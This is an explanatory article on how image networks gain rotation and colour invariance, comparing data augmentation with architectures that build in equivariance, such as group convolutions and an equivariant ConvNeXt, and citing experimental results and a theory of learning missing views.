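With only one ball, the two kinds of augmentation protected the robot equally well from the spotlight. With two balls in normal light, the model trained with changing hues failed 41 times out of 80, and in 37 of those it went for the wrong colour. A robot that chose between the balls at random would pick the wrong one about 40 times. The model without augmentation failed 17 times, only twice because of colour, and the one trained with fixed hues never chose the wrong colour.

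This is because a hue rotation can turn the red ball blue in the training data, while the instruction still refers to a red ball and the recorded movement still goes to the same ball. For this task, hue rotation changes the correct answer, just as a half turn changes a 6 into a 9. Saturation and brightness can vary widely without making a red ball blue.

Fixing the hue also helped when the colours were closer together. When the robot had to choose between red and pink objects, it succeeded 82.5% of the time with the model trained with a fixed hue and 50.0% of the time with the model trained with changing hues.

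The results were much less clear for a second model, π0.5. In normal light, it chose the correct ball, red or blue, and completed the task in 47.5% of attempts without augmentation, 40.0% with changing hues and 51.3% with fixed hues. Each figure comes from 80 attempts, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Even without augmentation, 83% of the model's failures involved the wrong ball. It was already poor at telling the colours apart, so augmentation could not have made it much worse. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its original training is the cause.

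## Rotation built into the network or learned from data

In both random augmentation and worst-of-ten training, the network learns invariance from transformed images. The alternative is to build rotation into its structure, as alias-free networks do for shifts and colour-equivariant layers do for hue.

### Group convolution for quarter turns

The standard method comes from Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. A group is a set of transformations in which any two, done one after the other, amount to a third member of the set, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. A network for classifying images uses it in four steps:

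1. Turn each filter by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so that four copies share one set of weights.
2. Apply all four copies to the image, which gives four linked feature maps.
3. Do the same in every later layer, with filters that take in all four maps.
4. After the last layer, keep the largest of the four values at each position, then pool over positions.

Write f for the image, ψ for the filter and R for a quarter turn. In the first layer, the value at position x in map number r is

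Σ_y f(y) ψ(R⁻ʳ(y − x)), with r = 0, 1, 2 or 3.

In this example, a 2 × 2 filter with rows 1, 1 and −1, −1 responds where an image is bright above and dark below. The image is 3 × 3 pixels, with a short bright bar at the top left (1 1 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0). A quarter turn clockwise moves the bar to the top of the right-hand edge (0 0 1 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 0). The table gives the four maps for both images, with a slash between rows.

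| Copy of the filter | Bright side | Map, original image | Map, turned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | top | 2 1 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 1 |
| 90° | right | 0 −1 / 0 0 | 0 2 / 0 1 |
| 180° | bottom | −2 −1 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 −1 |
| 270° | left | 0 1 / 0 0 | 0 −2 / 0 −1 |

Turning the original's 0° map clockwise gives the turned image's 90° map. Every other map also turns and moves down one row, with the last moving to the top. This is equivariance, since turning the image rotates and permutes the maps in a known way. Taking the largest value across the maps at each position removes the permutation, giving 2 1 / 0 0 for the original and 0 2 / 0 1 for the turned image. Averaging over positions then removes the rotation, giving 0.75 for both.

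In later layers, each filter has a separate grid of weights for each of the four maps. A corner detector might combine "bright at the top" with "bright on the right". To detect the same corner after a clockwise quarter turn, it has to combine "bright on the right" with "bright at the bottom", so the program turns each grid and moves it to the next map.

With four maps per filter, each filter in the next layer needs four times as many weights. Cohen and Welling therefore halved the number of filters, which kept the total number of weights about the same. But the network has twice as many maps, each computed from twice as many maps in the previous layer, so it does roughly four times as much arithmetic.

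"Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks" tested group convolution on MNIST digits turned by random angles in both training and testing. A standard seven-layer network had an error rate of 5.03%, and the version with group convolution had 2.28%. A third network, which pooled over the four filter orientations after every layer, had 3.21%. Pooling early discards the relative orientation of parts, so later layers can't detect whether two strokes meet at the correct angle.

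Group convolution also helped on CIFAR-10, where objects are nearly always upright. Building in quarter turns and reflections reduced the error rate of a 44-layer ResNet from 9.45% to 6.46%, or from 5.61% to 4.94% when both versions were trained with small shifts and mirror images. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce those exact figures but also found that group convolution reduced error, from 13.10% to 8.06% without the shifts and mirror images and from 7.66% to 5.78% with them. Group convolution probably helps here because edges and corners occur in every orientation even when whole objects don't.

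### Where the guarantee stops

A quarter turn moves every weight in a square filter to another place on the grid. A 45-degree turn puts most of them between grid points, so the program has to estimate new values. In *GC-LIF*, Luu, Luu and Thang (2026) built networks with four and with eight rotations, and equivariance was exact with four but approximate with eight. Engstrom and colleagues searched rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and quarter-turn equivariance covers none of those angles except zero.

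For quarter turns, building equivariance into the network can help more than training on turned images. Luu and colleagues worked with spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, on five sets of small images. In nine of ten comparisons, their equivariant network outperformed an ordinary spiking network trained on turned images, even though it had never trained on such images itself. Networks without built-in equivariance lost up to 72 points of accuracy.

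Pooling over orientations is harmful where orientation matters. For example, a printed 6 and a printed 9 get identical scores. Handwritten digits are affected less, evidently because most handwritten 6s are not simply inverted 9s. Cohen and Welling's network had an error rate of 2.28%. If it had been guessing between 6s and 9s, which make up about a fifth of the digits, its error rate would have been about 10%.

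A network can also keep the four maps separate and give each orientation its own weights in the final layer. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) tested an equivariant network of this general kind on a task where a quarter turn changes one class into the other. With 400 training images, it was 97.2% accurate, while a standard convolutional network was no better than chance, whether trained with or without rotated copies. With 2,000 images or more, the equivariant network and both versions of the standard network were about equally accurate.

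### ConvNeXt with and without built-in rotation

In the most thorough recent comparison, from November 2026, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (*Benefit of Structured Representations*) rebuilt ConvNeXt to be equivariant to quarter turns. Both versions end with 768 features per image, and the new one divides these into 192 for each of four orientations. Sharing weights across orientations reduced the number of weights from 50.3 million to 8.4 million.

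Hölzl and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images each. One equivariant version passed features for all four orientations to the final layer, while another converted them beforehand into features that a quarter turn doesn't change. They also trained a standard ConvNeXt on images with random quarter turns. The table gives average accuracy on held-out images and consistency under quarter turns, in per cent. They measured consistency in a separate test, except for the last figure in the consistency column, which follows from the network's design.

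| Network | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.3 | 66 |
| Standard, trained with quarter turns | 49.5 | 90 |
| Equivariant, orientation kept | 67.5 | 69 |
| Equivariant, orientation removed | 62.5 | 100 |

The most accurate network was hardly more consistent than the standard one. Its internal representation changed predictably when an image turned, but its final layer could still respond differently to upright and inverted aircraft, and did. When Hölzl and colleagues replaced the final layer's four sets of weights with their average, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. The network's 10-point lead over the standard one therefore came from learning more from few images, because it didn't have to learn each pattern separately in four orientations, rather than from invariance.

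Augmentation lowered accuracy by almost 8 points, probably because it made the networks learn views that never appeared in the mostly upright test images. The equivariant network's advantage may also come partly from having fewer weights, since a network with 50 million weights can easily memorise a few thousand images. In a side test with a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain from equivariance was 4.8 points instead of 11.8.

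The gain shrank as the training set grew. For N training images, the fitted line was

gain = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N,

which gives about 14 points for 10,000 images, 4 points for 100,000 and none for 267,000. Nine collections that differ in many other ways can't fix the break-even point precisely. How much the images varied in orientation did not predict the gain. It was largest, at 27.9 points, for photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always upright, and smallest, at 1.8, for microscope images of tissue, which have no natural "up". The tissue collection was also the largest.

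Pretraining both networks on ImageNet before training them on each collection reversed the result. The standard network then scored higher on all nine collections, by an average of 2.8 points.

### Would i.i.d. accuracy have predicted the shifted results?

Hölzl and colleagues also tested the networks on images from other sources. The table gives the equivariant network's lead over the standard one, in percentage points. The first three pairs of networks were each trained from scratch on the collection listed for that pair. ImageNet-V2 is the new test set that Recht and colleagues collected.

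| Training images | Lead on i.i.d. images | Shifted test set | Lead on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | +15.2 | Tsinghua Dogs | +15.3 |
| PCam (tissue) | +1.8 | Slides from other hospitals | +2.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | +2.7 | Places365 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet | – | ImageNet-V2 | −4.5 |

In the three rows with both figures, the network that did better on the i.i.d. images also did better on the shifted images, and its lead differed by at most about 1.3 points between the two sets. The two small leads were in the opposite order on the shifted images, but they are close enough for chance to have reversed them.

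The paper's tables do not include an i.i.d. lead for ImageNet. Extending the fitted line to ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images predicts a lead of about 6.6 points for the standard network. This extrapolates far beyond the fitted data, but the predicted direction is right and agrees with the standard network's lead after pretraining.

These shifts involve new cameras, hospitals and photographers, not rotation. Accuracy on i.i.d. test images can predict performance under such shifts and still be a poor guide to performance on rotated images. For quarter turns, the least accurate of the four networks had a consistency of 90%, while the most accurate had 69%.

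### Whether learned invariance reaches other classes

A network that learns to handle rotation from data needs images of rotated objects, but ordinary datasets contain far more images of some classes than of others. It would help if a network trained on thousands of rotated cups could apply what it learned to a rare kind of jug.

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether rotation invariance transfers between classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They gave each training image one random rotation and cut the classes to sizes ranging from 4,828 images to five. They then measured how much the network's predicted probabilities changed when they rotated test images from every class.

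The networks were far more invariant for the large classes than for the small ones. The same happened when the images varied in background brightness or stroke thickness instead of angle. Showing the small classes more often late in training helped somewhat, but it only repeated the same few rotated images. In another test, every class had the same number of original characters, and the large classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them. The networks were still more invariant for the large classes, so invariance for a class depended mainly on how many transformations the network had seen for that class.

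This fits Biscione and Bowers's finding that a network never recognised a letter outside the one quadrant where training had shown it.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues trained a generator to learn the typical variations from the whole dataset, then used it to create new versions of images from small classes. Average accuracy per class rose from 64.5% to 75.2% on traffic signs and from 42.2% to 50.0% on characters with varied backgrounds. The method brought no improvement on a collection of 8,142 species. They didn't try it on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images.

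### When a network can fill in a missing angle

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) rotated every MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the resulting images except the upright ones of a single class, such as the 5s. A convolutional network, a vision transformer and a simpler network without convolution all did well on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training data, but considerably worse on upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more angles did, because the missing view was then closer to views in the training set. Perin and Deny also developed a theory to explain these results.

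The theory treats a very wide network as a method that predicts a label from the similarity between images, where the architecture determines what counts as similar. In the simplest case there are two objects, with the labels +1 and −1, and the network has seen every turned copy of both except one. List the copies alternately, first object, second object, first object and so on, and let λ₀, λ₁, ... be the strengths of the different frequencies in their similarities. The error on the missing copy is

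ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies),

where λ_N belongs to the fastest alternation, the one that matches the labels. An error above 1 puts the prediction on the wrong side of zero.

Suppose the objects are a 4 (+1) and a 6 (−1), each upright and upside down, and the upside-down 4 is missing from training. Each image has a similarity of 1 with itself, b with the other view of the same digit, and a with either view of the other digit. The four frequency strengths are then 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, the last of which is λ_N.

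| Same digit, other view (b) | Different digits (a) | Error | Prediction for the inverted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 | +0.47 (correct) |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 (wrong) |

In the second row, the inverted 4 resembles the 6s more than it resembles the upright 4, and Perin and Deny point out that this can happen with real digits. The network classifies the missing view correctly only if that view is already similar enough to others with the same label. The calculation cannot use the fact that the 6 kept its label when it was turned upside down.

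A network with the right symmetry built in is the exception. If the missing view is a cyclic shift, a stride-one convolutional network with global average pooling and wrap-around edges gives it the same features as the other views, so the error is zero. Such a network also had remarkably small, though nonzero, errors for rotations. Perin and Deny suspect that it uses local patterns that remain intact under rotation.

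Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. The evidence from digits supports this well, but the theory assumes networks of unlimited width whose measure of similarity stays fixed during training. They accept that networks that learn new features might do better on richer images. Biscione and Bowers's pretrained networks learned new objects in one position and recognised them in others, which suggests that some learned invariances do carry over.

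### What augmentation changes inside a network

A network that sees every class in many transformed versions can learn something more general than a list of views. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (October 2026), Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues trained small transformers to recognise objects from clouds of points in 3D space. They limited the number of transformed copies and examined the attention maps, which record how much weight the network gives to every other point when it processes a given point.

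For rotation, the attention maps hardly changed when an object turned. The weight depends on a score,

score = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the positions of two points and B is a learned table of numbers. If B simply multiplies by a constant, the score depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them, and a rotation changes neither. Training doesn't have to reach that exact form, because attention uses only the differences between a point's scores.

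For translation, the networks instead concentrated attention on one landmark point, and their next step worked roughly like subtracting the landmark's position from the others. If the points are at 2, 5 and 9 and the first is the landmark, they become 0, 3 and 7. After a shift of 10, the points are at 12, 15 and 19, and they also become 0, 3 and 7. For size, the networks relied on a normalisation step that rescales each point's features.

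These solutions extended to larger transformations than those used in training. The networks needed few transformed copies to learn rotation, translation or scaling, and more to learn combinations of them. Distortions that change angles, such as shearing, were hardest. But the networks received the coordinates of every point, which make geometry much easier to work with than pixels do. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave images to future work.

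In image networks, augmentation seems to change the outputs more than the internal structure. Hölzl and colleagues used one fixed linear rule to predict how a network's features would change after a quarter turn. The rule accounted for 28% of the variation in the standard ConvNeXt, 37% after training with quarter turns and 96% in the equivariant version. The same training had raised output consistency from 66% to 90%. *SEIS* (2026) used a different measure and found a clearer internal effect. Training on transformed images raised a ResNet-18's equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

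Training data can also contain varied orientations without augmentation. For networks trained on fluid flow, *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) found that the equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, whether or not the researchers added rotated copies. Photographs vary much less in orientation because photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways, a tendency known as photographer's bias.

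### Cost and coverage

Building rotation into a network no longer has to make it slow. Hölzl and colleagues' equivariant ConvNeXt needed 37% less arithmetic than the standard one, but at first it classified only 1,089 images per second, compared with 2,321. Most of the delay came from rearranging data in memory. After they optimised the code, both networks classified about 2,400 per second. Someone adopting the design would still have to do that optimisation, whereas augmentation works with any existing network and doesn't slow classification.

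A simpler way to get invariance from an existing network is to run it on an image in all four quarter-turn orientations and average the scores. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) say in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* that this limits accuracy for a given amount of computation, because the network processes the four copies separately and can't combine information from them until the end. They built quarter turns into Mamba, a newer design that scans the patches of an image in sequence. Their version matched or beat the original on most tests with 40 to 70% fewer weights.

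Augmentation covers more kinds of change than building rotation into the network, because it can include any transformation that a program can apply to a photograph, such as a 20-degree turn or a change of size. Neither approach can easily cover turns in depth, which require pictures from other viewpoints.

The two approaches can also be combined. Hölzl and colleagues trained their equivariant network on images randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees, rotations that its structure doesn't cover. Held-out accuracy rose on four of the nine collections but fell by 1.1 points on average, while the standard ConvNeXt's fell by 2.0 points.
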